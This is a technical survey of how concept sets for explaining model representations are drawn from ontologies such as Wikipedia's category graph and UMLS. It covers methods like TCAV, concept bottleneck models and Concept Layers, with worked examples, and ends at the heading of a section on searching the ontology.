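# Selecting concept sets from an ontology to explain model representations

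## What a concept set is and why it might come from an ontology

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a machine-learning model computes in terms of ideas that people already have names for. A neural network turns each text or image into a representation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it uses for the rest of its computation. Researchers also call this vector an embedding when it represents a whole text or image. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, so a concept-based method compares the vector with a list of concepts, such as "public health" or "striped", and returns the ones that fit best. Someone has to draw up this list, called the concept set, before the comparison.

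In early methods, researchers and domain experts wrote the list of concepts themselves. An algorithm can instead select the list from an ontology, a structured resource of named concepts and the relations between them. Wikipedia's category graph and a medical terminology both count as ontologies in this broad sense.

### One sentence, three concepts

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, built one of the simplest versions. Their encoder, a descendant of the language model RoBERTa, turns any text into 768 numbers. They also feed it the name of each concept, so that "disease outbreaks" gets a vector in the same space as the sentences: its concept vector. For a text with vector $l$ and a set of $n$ concepts with vectors $\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_n$, the explanation is a list of similarities,

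$$\langle \mathrm{sim}(l,\hat{c}_1),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(l,\hat{c}_n)\rangle$$

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, highest when they point the same way. A person reads the top few. For "This is now a very contagious virus", a sentence from a CNN article, the top three were "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy".

The scores depend on both the model and the text. For the phrase "Manhattan Project", the encoder ST5 ranked "nuclear technology" first, while SBERT, another encoder, ranked "city-states" first, followed by "New York City nightlife" and "theatre by city".

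Such a ranking always puts some concept first, whether or not it fits, and cannot include concepts outside the set. Simhi and Markovitch tested their method only on sorting texts by topic, because their Wikipedia concepts did not include the ones needed to judge sentiment. The encoder may well place a furious review and a delighted review of the same restaurant far apart, but an explanation using these concepts could mention only restaurants and food. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reports a similar gap for images, where earlier analyses of single neurons could identify the objects a neuron responded to, but not the visual properties that triggered its response.

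A missing concept can also make the concepts on the list look incoherent. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both shrink, and the traveller can't explain why without the concept of depth.

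Explaining representations with concepts relies on the assumption that networks encode ideas as directions in the representation space, so that one can measure how strongly a vector points towards "virus" or "striped". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls this assumption by its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. There is less agreement on what counts as a concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines it as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), computed from the representation. Such a function doesn't need a name, but an explanation meant for people has to name its concepts, and an ontology can supply those names.

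### Describing a model, or building the concepts in

A concept set has two uses, and one is to describe a finished model without changing it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this with TCAV, the method they introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to an image classifier, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, around 30 in some of their experiments, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's vectors for those pictures from its vectors for random ones. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the model's score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a map from the model's space to a space of human concepts, and they accept that the map will leave parts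 of the model unexplained and will not reach every human concept.

The other use makes the concepts part of the model. In a concept bottleneck model, a first part $g$ predicts named concepts from the input and a second part $f$ predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) brought this design back into general use. Its model for grading knee arthritis predicts 10 clinical variables from each x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then predicts the grade from those variables. Its bird model identifies a bird as one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees that the arthritis model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value and see how the grade changes.

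*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) inserts a layer of concepts into an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal vector, which has 384 numbers in their experiments, into scores for 100 Wikipedia concepts. It then converts the scores back into a vector of the original length and passes it to the later layers. Bidusa and Markovitch briefly retrain those later layers to compensate for the information lost in the conversion.

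Each use has a drawback. Kim and colleagues point out that switching to an interpretable design is expensive for anyone who already has a model that works well. Bidusa and Markovitch argue that a description from outside often misses how the model reasons. Such a description can also fail because the model never learned the concept. When Koh and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read the bird attributes out of an ordinary classifier, the average error was 9.3 per cent, against 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models.

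The choice of list therefore matters more when the concepts are built into the model. If a description omits "waiting time", the reader doesn't learn that the model uses it. Omitting it from a bottleneck prevents the model from using it at all, unless the scores of other concepts carry the same information, which researchers call leakage.

### The case against picking concepts by hand

The most obvious objection is the amount of work required. Koh and colleagues need every training example labeled for each concept as well as for the answer. Their bird labels were noisy enough that they settled each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label. TCAV takes much less work, but someone still has to collect examples for each concept, so the work grows with the number of concepts and the lists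 stay short.

People also test only the concepts they think of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues warn in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". Their method cuts the images of a class into segments, groups the segments that the network represents alike, and scores each group for importance. For basketball images, the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. TCAV could also have measured the importance of jerseys, but only if someone had thought to test that concept.

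The bias continues after the test. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of reviews reasonably well. Once the unit is labelled "sentiment", a reader assumes that it matches the human idea and stops looking for differences.

Both problems stem from the assumption that a network works with the categories people select beforehand. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) calls this "an as-yet unfounded conjecture", and there is some evidence against it. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and then taught them to four grandmasters. The concepts were new even to top players, so no expert would have listed them in advance.

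The strength of the objection to hand-picked lists depends on the task. Radiologists themselves use Koh's ten x-ray variables to grade arthritis, and the best bottleneck models built on those variables had a slightly lower error than the unrestricted model (0.418 against 0.441). On birds, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the unrestricted model. A hand-picked list can do very well when a profession already has a vocabulary for exactly the question at hand. The objection is strongest for models that handle many subjects and for anyone who hopes to learn something unexpected.

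An ontology does not rule out the conjecture either, because people wrote its categories too, long before anyone looked at the model. But the list can be far longer, and the people who wrote it had no theory about this particular model to confirm. This would not satisfy Hewitt and colleagues, who hold that humans and machines divide up the world differently and that people will need new words for the machine's concepts, though they grant that a long description in existing words might capture any one of them.

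### Other sources, and what an ontology adds

Concept sets can also come from sources other than an ontology. Some methods use a list of frequent English words, which Dalal and colleagues consider adequate for general use but too coarse for gene studies or medical diagnosis. Others use a language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has one list the most important features for recognising each class, but five runs of the whole procedure on one dataset produced sets that overlapped only moderately. A third source is the model under study. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues extract features with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of a large learned list). They then have a language model name the features, but caution that each name "is only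 a hypothesis". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) recommends this kind of detection to avoid preconceptions about which concepts matter.

An ontology stands out first for its size. The Wikipedia-derived hierarchy that Dalal and colleagues use has about two million classes. An ontology also records how its entries relate, which a flat list of words does not. For example, "public health" sits directly under "health" in Wikipedia's category graph, so if "health" is too vague, an algorithm can search the classes below it for a narrower concept.

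The relations in an ontology arrange its concepts into levels of abstraction. Simhi and Markovitch count 37 categories one step below the root of their graph, 706 at two steps and 3,467 at three. Hewitt and colleagues observe that useful words lie between two extremes. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while a word like "thing" applies to everything and so conveys no information. An ontology lets one choose broader or narrower concepts, and the granularity of a concept set is how broad or narrow its concepts are.

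An ontology also records where each concept came from. In YAGO, a knowledge base derived automatically from Wikipedia, the name of the class for singers includes the identifier of the matching entry in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word senses. A reader can look up that entry to see what the class covers, but a phrase generated by a language model has no such entry.

People still have to make several decisions. Dalal and colleagues say that software could run every step of their procedure except choosing and supplying a suitable ontology. People also have to supply the contextual corpus (the sample of texts or images that guides the search), write the rule the algorithm uses to choose between categories, and set the number of concepts. Simhi and Markovitch mostly used 768, and Bidusa and Markovitch 100. The search can return unexpected concepts. With Yelp reviews as the corpus, Bidusa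 and Markovitch's search returned "potato museums" along with "cuisine" and "pubs".

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used Wikipedia as a source of concepts before the models it now helps to explain existed. *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2007) proposed representing the meaning of a text as a weighted list of Wikipedia articles, each standing for one concept. The method starts from a large table with a row for every word and a column for every article. An entry is high when the word is frequent in that article and rare in the others. The vector of a text is the average of the rows of its words. In "I purchased a mouse and a screen", "mouse" and "screen" are both ambiguous, but both have weight on computing articles, so those articles rank highest in the average. The headline "Bernanke takes charge" yields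 "Federal Reserve", "Alan Greenspan" and "monetarism", none of which it mentions.

The method raised the best correlation with human judgements of how closely two pieces of language are related from 0.56 to 0.75 for single words and from 0.60 to 0.72 for texts. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2014), a longer account of the method, says that a set of concepts should cover many topics, be kept up to date, contain concepts that people recognise and use, and include a text for each concept. It contrasts the method with Latent Semantic Analysis, a statistical technique whose dimensions have no names. Each dimension of the method's own vectors is labelled with the title of a Wikipedia article, so people can read the vectors directly. Neural encoders, which came later, again produce vectors with unnamed dimensions, so their representations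 have to be translated into named concepts.

Idahl, Khosla and Anand (2019), in *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases*, tried such a translation on node embeddings, vectors that represent the items in a network. Their network consisted of Wikipedia pages and the links between them. Their simpler method averaged the vectors of all pages under a YAGO class and measured how far the page for Albert Einstein lay from that average. The second method learned a separate projection for each class, with larger errors for broad classes such as "person" than for narrow ones such as "theoretical physicist". For Donald Trump, one ranking put "leaders of organizations" first, a true description that YAGO did not list. Idahl and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal, and it rests on two people and a few classes. In 2022 Simhi and Markovitch, the latter a co-author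 of the 2007 paper, had an algorithm choose the concepts as well. Hitzler's group, which includes Dalal, came to ontologies from research on the Semantic Web, with a logical technique called Concept Induction.

### Coverage, faithfulness, readability

Three criteria help to judge a concept set, whatever its source. Coverage is how much of what the representation encodes the set can express. Many authors measure completeness, which is narrower. De Santis and colleagues describe it as having concepts sufficient to recover the model's prediction, so it excludes anything the vector encodes that doesn't affect the output. Dalal and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of examples that a logical expression sorts correctly, and "induction coverage score" is a safer name for that.

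Faithfulness is the degree to which the named concepts are what the model actually encodes or uses. Simhi and Markovitch separate it from the other two with a thought experiment in which each of an encoder's dimensions gets a random English word as its name. The renaming loses no information, so a classifier that runs on the renamed dimensions always agrees with the original. Every label is also a word that people know, but because the labels are random, nobody can learn anything about the model from them.

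Readability is how well people can understand and use the concepts. Among other things, it requires that different people interpret a concept the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants groups of image segments that their method had found and asked them to describe each group in one word. On average, 56 per cent of participants gave the most common word or a synonym.

The criteria for a good concept set can conflict, as an invented example shows. A team wants to explain a model that sorts restaurant reviews into good and bad, and starts with four concepts: "food", "service", "price" and "music". This set is easy to read, but the model's vectors have 768 dimensions and four concept vectors span at most four of them. If the model also encodes how long the guest waited, the set may be unable to express it. So the team adds Wikipedia categories until there are 768 concepts. Provided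 that no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, the dot products with all 768 determine the original vector exactly, so coverage is complete in the mathematical sense. But a reader now has to interpret 768 numbers, many of them for near-duplicate concepts. The explanation may also be less faithful, since a complaint about cold potato soup could score high on "potato museums" because of a shared word, even though the model based its verdict on "cold". If the team then keeps only the dozen concepts that change the verdict when their scores are altered, the set becomes readable again and closer to what the model uses, but it covers little of what the vectors encode beyond this one task.

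The trade-off is probably milder within a single task than that story suggests. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) reports that vocabularies of thousands of concepts make specialised models harder to inspect and correct. Its method adds concepts one at a time from a sparse autoencoder's features, each time choosing the one that best explains the remaining gap between the current set and an unrestricted model. Across eight image and text datasets, it stayed close to that model's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. Much of what a representation encodes is irrelevant to any one task, so a short list can omit it with little loss. A set meant for general use cannot leave out as much.

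## Preparing the ontology and linking its entries to the model

A published ontology needs preparation before an algorithm can search it. Some of its links would misdirect the search, and its entries are only names, which have no position in the model's representation space until the model processes them. This preparation limits every later step, because a search can select only entries that the ontology contains and that its links can reach.

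### The candidate resources

Ontologies differ most in what their links mean. Under the strict definition in *Machine Knowledge* (2020), an account of how to build knowledge bases, class A is a subclass of class B if every instance of A is also an instance of B. Every guitarist is a musician, so "guitarists" is a subclass of "musicians". WordNet, the dictionary of word senses, follows this rule. Each of its links joins a narrower sense to a broader one, called its hypernym. Wikipedia's category graph is looser. Anyone can edit it, and a link does not record whether the narrower category is a kind of the broader one, a part of it or just a related topic.

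In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues built the hierarchy of about two million classes that Hitzler's group uses for Concept Induction. They turned every Wikipedia category into a class, every article into an instance of its categories, and every subcategory link into a subclass link. Visiting the category pages one by one took about five days, so they switched to Wikipedia's downloadable database, which let them produce the graph in an hour.

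Medicine has resources with more exact links. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, has logical definitions as well as subclass links. For example, it defines "disorder of endocrine system" as a disease whose finding site is a structure of the endocrine system (Dilworth, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*). SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025) gives the terminology's current size. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of 190 vocabularies that includes SNOMED CT. Release 2025AB of the UMLS has about 3.49 million concepts (NLM, 2025).

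| Resource | Subject | Concepts | Links | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia category graph | General | 1,901,708 | 5.96 million, unlabelled | Sarker and colleagues |
| Wikipedia hierarchy without cycles | General | 1,860,342 | 3.97 million, all read as subclass links | Sarker and colleagues |
| WordNet | General vocabulary | Over 100,000 word senses | From narrower to broader sense | *Machine Knowledge* |
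| SNOMED CT, July 2025 | Clinical medicine | 374,672 | 1.30 million, subclass links and defining relations | SNOMED International |
| UMLS, release 2025AB | Biomedicine | About 3.49 million | Many types, from 190 vocabularies | NLM |

UMLS does not merge its vocabularies into one hierarchy. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,037 types of relation in UMLS, which NLM also sorts into 13 broad categories. Searching UMLS from broad to narrow concepts therefore requires deciding which relations lead from a concept to a narrower one. Following every relation is impractical: when Zeng and colleagues started from the concepts in a typical medical research question, two steps led to thousands of concepts and five steps to more than a million.

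According to Zeng and colleagues, graphs of everyday knowledge such as ConceptNet are orders of magnitude sparser than UMLS. ConceptNet links common words and phrases by relations like "used for" and "part of". It could suit a model of ordinary text, but a search for narrower concepts would have to ignore most of its relation types. The Gene Ontology has a much smaller scope, covering what genes and their products do and where in the cell they do it. UMLS includes it, so a team studying a model of gene data can use it alone or with the other UMLS vocabularies.

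Sarker and colleagues compared their Wikipedia hierarchy with SUMO, a smaller ontology of 4,558 concepts that specialists curate, to try to measure whether a larger ontology gives better explanations. They used photographs in which people had labelled the objects. In five comparisons between types of scene, software searched each ontology for class expressions that fit one type and exclude the other. The average induction coverage score was higher for Wikipedia in four comparisons and equal in the fifth.

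However, three of the comparisons used very uneven groups, which makes the scores hard to interpret. With 4 workrooms and 55 warehouses, an expression for "workroom" that matches no pictures sorts 55 of the 59 correctly and scores 0.93, the same as Wikipedia's average. For "warehouse", an expression that matches every picture would also score 0.93, while Wikipedia averaged 0.56 and SUMO 0.24. In the two more balanced comparisons, both ontologies scored 0.72 on markets, and Wikipedia scored 0.61 to SUMO's 0.53 on mountains. These results are weak evidence that Wikipedia's two million classes work better than SUMO's five thousand.

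### Releases and filters

An ontology's name does not identify a fixed list of concepts, because large ontologies change all the time and most projects use only part of them. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that use UMLS to help language models answer medical questions. Of these, 21 did not state which release they used. The other four each used a different release, ranging from about 3.4 to 4.7 million concepts. None of the 25 used all of UMLS, yet 15 list no filter on vocabularies, relations or concept types.

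Filtering an ontology by source can remove nearly all the concepts that software would recognise in a text. Several systems in the review kept only two sources, a drug database and a disease database. When Zeng and colleagues applied this filter to medical exam questions, the average number of UMLS concepts their software recognised per question fell from 67.5 to about one.

The exam scores hardly changed, though. They retrained one system, QA-GNN, with four releases and two filtered versions, and its accuracy stayed between 37.5 and 38.7 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent with an empty graph. A question-answering model can still use what it learned in training, but an explanation cannot include a concept that the filter removed. The release and the filter should therefore matter more for concept sets than they did for these exam scores, and nobody can rebuild the list of concepts without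 knowing both.

The record also has to be exact because new releases are frequent. NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) announced the successor to 2025AB on 4 May 2026. SNOMED CT's international edition is updated monthly, and each release can add or retire entries. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists three laboratory concepts retired as vague or not clinically useful, including "feature of entity" and "fluid observable". A search of the June edition could still have selected them.

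### Circular and topical links

Wikipedia's categories contain cycles, in which a chain of links leads back to where it began. Sarker and colleagues found one in DBpedia, a knowledge base that takes its categories from Wikipedia. "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" each appear as the broader category of the other. If both were subclass links, the two classes would have the same members, so everything founded in Asia in 1949 would have been founded in India. A program that climbs from a category to broader ones can also loop forever unless it records the categories it has visited.

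To remove the cycles, Sarker and colleagues use a program that goes through the graph level by level from the top category, "Main topic classifications". If A leads to B, B leads to E, and E leads back to A, the program keeps the first two links and discards the third, because it closes the loop. The resulting hierarchy keeps 98 per cent of the categories but only 67 per cent of the subclass links. They consider the loss of information minimal, mainly because most of the subclass links they looked up in SUMO and DBpedia were still in the hierarchy. But that check covered only 22 concepts, and which links the program discards depends on the order in which it visits the categories, without any test of whether the links are correct. *SUBMASSIVE* (2024) describes an algorithm for the same problem that is designed to remove as few links as possible.

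Simhi and Markovitch define a category's depth as the length of the shortest path from the root. They can measure it even when the ontology contains cycles, because going around a cycle never shortens a path.

Breaking cycles does not remove the topical links. In the cycle-free hierarchy, "building" is still listed as a subclass of "engineering", "currency" of "international trade" and "sound" of "consciousness". These links fail the strict definition of a subclass because, for example, a building is not an instance of engineering. The hierarchy also lists 114 parents for "fish".

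The harm a topical link does depends on the method. Concept Induction uses the links to infer class membership, so a photograph that shows a building also counts as an example of engineering and of every class above engineering. Each further topical link in the chain takes the conclusion further from what the picture shows. Simhi and Markovitch's method uses the links only to help decide which concepts to list. It then compares the model's vector with each concept separately, so a concept's parents do not affect its score.

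Even there, a topical link can waste a place on a short list. Bidusa and Markovitch define a link in their ontology as "type of", but they take the links from Wikipedia's category graph, where many links don't have that meaning. Their list of concepts for restaurant reviews includes "salt museums" and "chocolate museums" as well as the "potato museums" already mentioned, probably because Wikipedia's editors file museums about food under food. The list has only 100 places, so each of these museum concepts takes one that a more useful concept could have had.

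### The siblings score

Simhi and Markovitch try to detect topical links from the shape of the graph alone. They assume that the children of a category resemble each other if they are all kinds of that category, and they measure resemblance by shared parents. For a link from parent $p$ to child $c$, let $S$ be the set of $p$'s other children, the siblings of $c$. The siblings score of the link is

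$$\mathrm{score}(p,c)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{|\mathrm{parents}(c)\cap\mathrm{parents}(s)|}{|\mathrm{parents}(c)|}$$

The score is the share of $c$'s parents that a sibling also has, averaged over the siblings. For each category, Simhi and Markovitch then remove the 35 per cent of its parent links with the lowest scores.

A small invented graph shows how this works. The category "wine museums" has three parents: "food museums", "industry museums" and "wine". Its siblings have these parents:

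| Sibling | Its parents | Share of the parents of "wine museums" |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate museums | Food museums, industry museums, chocolate | 2/3 |
| Bread museums | Food museums, bread | 1/3 |
| Textile museums | Industry museums, textiles | 1/3 |
| Red wines | Wine | 1/3 |
| Winemakers | Wine, people in the drinks trade | 1/3 |

The siblings of wine museums under "food museums" are the chocolate and bread museums, so that link scores (2/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1/2. Under "industry museums", the siblings are the chocolate and textile museums, which also gives 1/2. Under "wine", they are red wines and winemakers, which gives 1/3. Thirty-five per cent of three links is about one, so the method removes the lowest-scoring link, the one to "wine". This is correct, because a wine museum is a kind of museum, not a kind of wine.

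The method can also remove the wrong link. Suppose the editors had filed "wine museums" under "food museums", "wine" and "wine culture", and wine festivals and wine magazines under both "wine" and "wine culture". Each topical link would then score 2/3, because the festivals and magazines share two of the three parents. The chocolate and bread museums share only "food museums", so that link would score 1/3 and the method would remove it, even though it is the only true subclass link. The score measures whether editors filed the siblings consistently, and they can file by topic as consistently as by kind.

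Removing a fixed share of each category's parent links is also crude. The rule removes about a third of the links even when all of them are sound, and it leaves most of the topical links in place when a category has mostly topical ones. For "fish", which has 114 parents, it would remove about 40 links. Simhi and Markovitch tested how sensitive their results were to two other settings, but not to this one.

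Every sibling shares at least the parent $p$, so the score is never below one divided by the number of $c$'s parents. A category with only one parent therefore always gets the maximum score of 1, provided that it has siblings. This does not affect comparisons between the parents of one category, because the denominator is the same for all of them. But the search also uses the score to choose among a category's children, which favours children with few parents, whatever their links mean.

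### Turning an entry into a concept vector

The next step connects the cleaned graph to the model. Simhi and Markovitch write the encoder as a function $f$ from texts to vectors, and add a function $\tau$ (tau) that turns each concept into a text. The concept vector is then

$$\hat{c}=f(\tau(c))$$

The model under study produces the concept vectors itself, so the method needs no training and no access to the model's internal parts. The method requires a single vector per text, but BERT and GPT-2 compute one for every token (a word or piece of a word), so for these models Simhi and Markovitch averaged the token vectors in a layer.

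The simplest choice for $\tau$ is the concept's name, which averages 4.25 words in their Wikipedia graph. They also tried a longer version, $\hat\tau$, which adds the names of the two children with the highest siblings scores. If these were "public health" and "health disasters", the text for "health" would be "health such as public health and health disasters". The longer text gives the encoder some of the knowledge in the ontology and is closer to the full sentences on which many encoders were trained.

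Simhi and Markovitch found that the two versions gave almost the same results. They trained one classifier on the original vectors and another on the concept scores, and counted how often both classifiers gave the same answer. On seven datasets, switching to $\hat\tau$ changed this agreement by at most one percentage point. For example, it rose from 61 to 62 per cent on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and fell from 85 to 84 per cent on DBpedia.

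However, as in the thought experiment with random labels, the classifier doesn't use the concepts' names, so this test provides little evidence about whether any particular concept vector fits its name. If the encoder represents "saints" as a football team, the classifier will be just as accurate, but a person who reads the score for "saints" will think of religion.

Something similar may have happened with the phrase "FC Barcelona", for which the encoder SRoBERTa ranked "teams" first, "sport by city" second and "saints" third. Several sports teams are called the "Saints", so the encoder may have responded to that meaning, but we can't tell from the explanation alone. For the sentence about a very contagious virus, "viral marketing" ranked fifth among all categories three steps from the root. Adding child categories to the text might help in such cases, since "saints such as" followed by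 two kinds of holy people is less likely to suggest a football team. Testing $\hat\tau$ only on ambiguous names would be more informative than averaging it over whole datasets.

Medical terminologies add a different difficulty because a concept can have several names. UMLS has 17.39 million names for 3.49 million concepts, about five per concept. In July 2026, SNOMED International revised more than 100 concepts so that the full name contains "ethanol" and the preferred name contains "alcohol", with "ethyl alcohol" as a synonym in some cases. An encoder may place "alcohol" near words about drinking and "ethanol" near words about chemistry. The explanation then depends partly on which name is used, so a study should report that choice.

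Bidusa and Markovitch also allow the text to be a definition or a collection of related texts instead of just a name. For an ontology with logical definitions, Dilworth and colleagues turn a definition into words with the template "something that [relation] some [other concept]". The resulting English is clumsy, but it includes information that the name may leave out.

Example inputs are another way to get a concept vector. TCAV derives its vector from pictures that show the concept, and Idahl and colleagues averaged the vectors of all Wikipedia pages in a class. Examples work for image classifiers that cannot take a name as input, and they show how the model processes members of the class rather than a phrase. But the vector also captures whatever else the examples have in common. If most pictures of "appliances" show kitchens, it will partly represent kitchens. Names are much more practical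 when a search may have to consider thousands of candidates.

Concept Induction links the ontology to the data through labels on the inputs. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses photographs from ADE20K in which people have marked the objects. If someone has marked a door, the program looks for a class named exactly "door" and attaches the photograph to it. The matching does not use the type of scene, such as "kitchen".

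Exact matching is simple and easy to check, but entries with the same name can have different meanings. Sarker and colleagues used it to find the 22 concepts that appear in all three of their ontologies, including "sound". In SUMO, "sound" is a body of water. In DBpedia it comes under "document" and "work", and in Wikipedia under "consciousness" and "mind".

Exact matching also misses concepts that people describe in their own words. Dilworth and colleagues examined 54,986 searches in an online SNOMED CT browser and found that only 15.1 per cent matched the terms of any concept. A search for "cold-induced tingling in fingers" gets no match, although SNOMED CT contains the broader concept "paresthesia of finger". Software that matches more loosely finds more concepts but also makes more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the links that two such programs made for 40 answer options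 in a medical exam. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, but only 35.6 per cent of its links were correct. The more cautious scispaCy found a correct concept for 36 options, and 46.7 per cent of its links were correct.

### From concept vectors to scores

Once every concept has a vector, the mapping of Simhi and Markovitch, which they call CES (Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces), is the list of similarities given earlier. For a text vector $l$ with $k$ numbers, and with the cosine as the similarity measure, it is

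$$\mathrm{CES}(l)=\left\langle \frac{\hat{c}_1\cdot l}{\|\hat{c}_1\|\,\|l\|},\ \dots,\ \frac{\hat{c}_n\cdot l}{\|\hat{c}_n\|\,\|l\|}\right\rangle$$

If the encoder produces vectors of length 1, as many sentence encoders do, the denominators are all 1 and each cosine is a plain dot product. One can then stack the concept vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$, with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and compute all the scores at once:

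$$\mathrm{CES}(l)=M\,l$$

The matrix form makes the computation fast. It also shows that the mapping is linear, so we can use linear algebra to find what it keeps and loses.

An invented encoder with three dimensions gives two concepts from the restaurant example, "food" and "service", the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). It gives a review the vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). All three vectors have length 1. The score for "food" is 0.6, and the score for "service" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.872. The third number in the review's vector, 0.48, affects neither score, so the explanation cannot show what that number encodes.

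The concept vectors also have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, so a review that scores high on "service" tends to score fairly high on "food" as well. A high score therefore does not measure how much the concept adds to what the others already express.

### The Concept Layer

The Concept Layer of Bidusa and Markovitch uses nearly the same matrix inside the model. They cut the model into $g$, the layers before the cut, and $h$, the layers after it. Their test model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has six layers, and they cut it between the fifth and sixth.

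To build the layer, Bidusa and Markovitch first compute new concept vectors by running each concept's text through $g$ alone, because the layer will compare concepts with the output of $g$ and not with the model's final output. They scale each concept vector to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix, again called $M$. For an input $t$, the layer computes $M\,g(t)$. Since $g(t)$ need not have length 1, these scores are cosines multiplied by the length of $g(t)$. Dividing by that length recovers the cosines for a person to read, while the undivided scores continue through the model.

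To convert the 100 scores back into a vector of 384 numbers, the layer uses the pseudo-inverse of $M$, written $M^{\dagger}$. No true inverse exists, because many different vectors give the same 100 scores. The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest of them, which is the part of the original vector that one can build by adding up multiples of the concept vectors. The whole model becomes

$$f^{C}(t)=h'\big(M^{\dagger}M\,g(t)\big)$$

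where $h'$ is a retrained version of $h$.

In the restaurant example, the layer receives the scores 0.6 and 0.872. The pseudo-inverse converts them into weights of 0.12 for "food" and 0.8 for "service". Adding the concept vectors with these weights gives (0.6, 0.64, 0), which keeps the first two numbers of the original vector and replaces the third with zero. The weight of "food" is much lower than its score because most of that score came from the overlap with "service". In the real model, 100 concept vectors can span at most 100 of the 384 dimensions, so the layer removes at least 284. Bidusa and Markovitch compare this to low-rank approximation, a standard way to simplify a network by restricting its vectors to fewer dimensions.

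Users can also intervene through the scores. They choose some concepts, and the layer multiplies those concepts' scores by a discount factor before converting the scores back. Because concepts overlap, this can also change the weights of concepts the user didn't choose. For example, if the user sets the score for "food" to zero, the layer has to find a vector that scores 0 on "food" and still 0.872 on "service". The result is (0, 1.09, 0), and the weight of "service" rises from 0.8 to 1.36.

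Near-duplicate concepts make this worse. For two concepts whose vectors have a cosine of $\rho$, the first weight is

$$w_1=\frac{s_1-\rho\,s_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores. With $\rho=0.6$ the denominator is 0.64. With $\rho=0.99$ it is about 0.02, and lowering one score by 0.1 changes its weight by about 5. Bidusa and Markovitch note that correlated concepts can leave the matrix poorly conditioned, the technical term for this sensitivity. It does no harm as long as nobody edits the scores, since in exact arithmetic the errors cancel on the way back. But it is a good reason to keep near-duplicates off the list when people are meant to intervene.

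Bidusa and Markovitch call the brief retraining of the later layers "welding". They run the same text through the original model and the altered one, and adjust $h'$ to reduce the distance between the two models' vectors at each stage after the cut. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and it needs no labels. They trained the general-use version on Wikipedia text for 15 rounds of about 22 minutes each, five and a half hours in total on a single graphics processor. Versions for a single task also used that task's training texts and took up to 30 minutes a round.

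The earlier part, $g$, stays frozen during welding because the concept vectors in $M$ are the ones $g$ computed for the concepts' texts. If welding changed $g$, then $g$ would compute a different vector for "food", but $M$ would still hold the old one, and the score labeled "food" would no longer measure similarity to that text. The layer itself has no parameters to train, because choosing the concepts fixes both $M$ and its pseudo-inverse.

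A second Concept Layer can go into the same model, but by the same reasoning it has to sit deeper than the first. Otherwise, welding it would retrain layers before the first Concept Layer, and the first layer's concept vectors would go out of date. The second layer's concept vectors have to come from the altered model, including the first Concept Layer, because that model now produces its input. Bidusa and Markovitch built such a version, with Concept Layers after the model's fourth and fifth layers.

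The design guarantees that everything the later layers receive has passed through the 100 scores, but separate tests are needed to check whether those layers use each score in line with the meaning of its name. The design also does not determine which 100 of the nearly two million concepts to use.

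## Searching the ontology for a set of a given size

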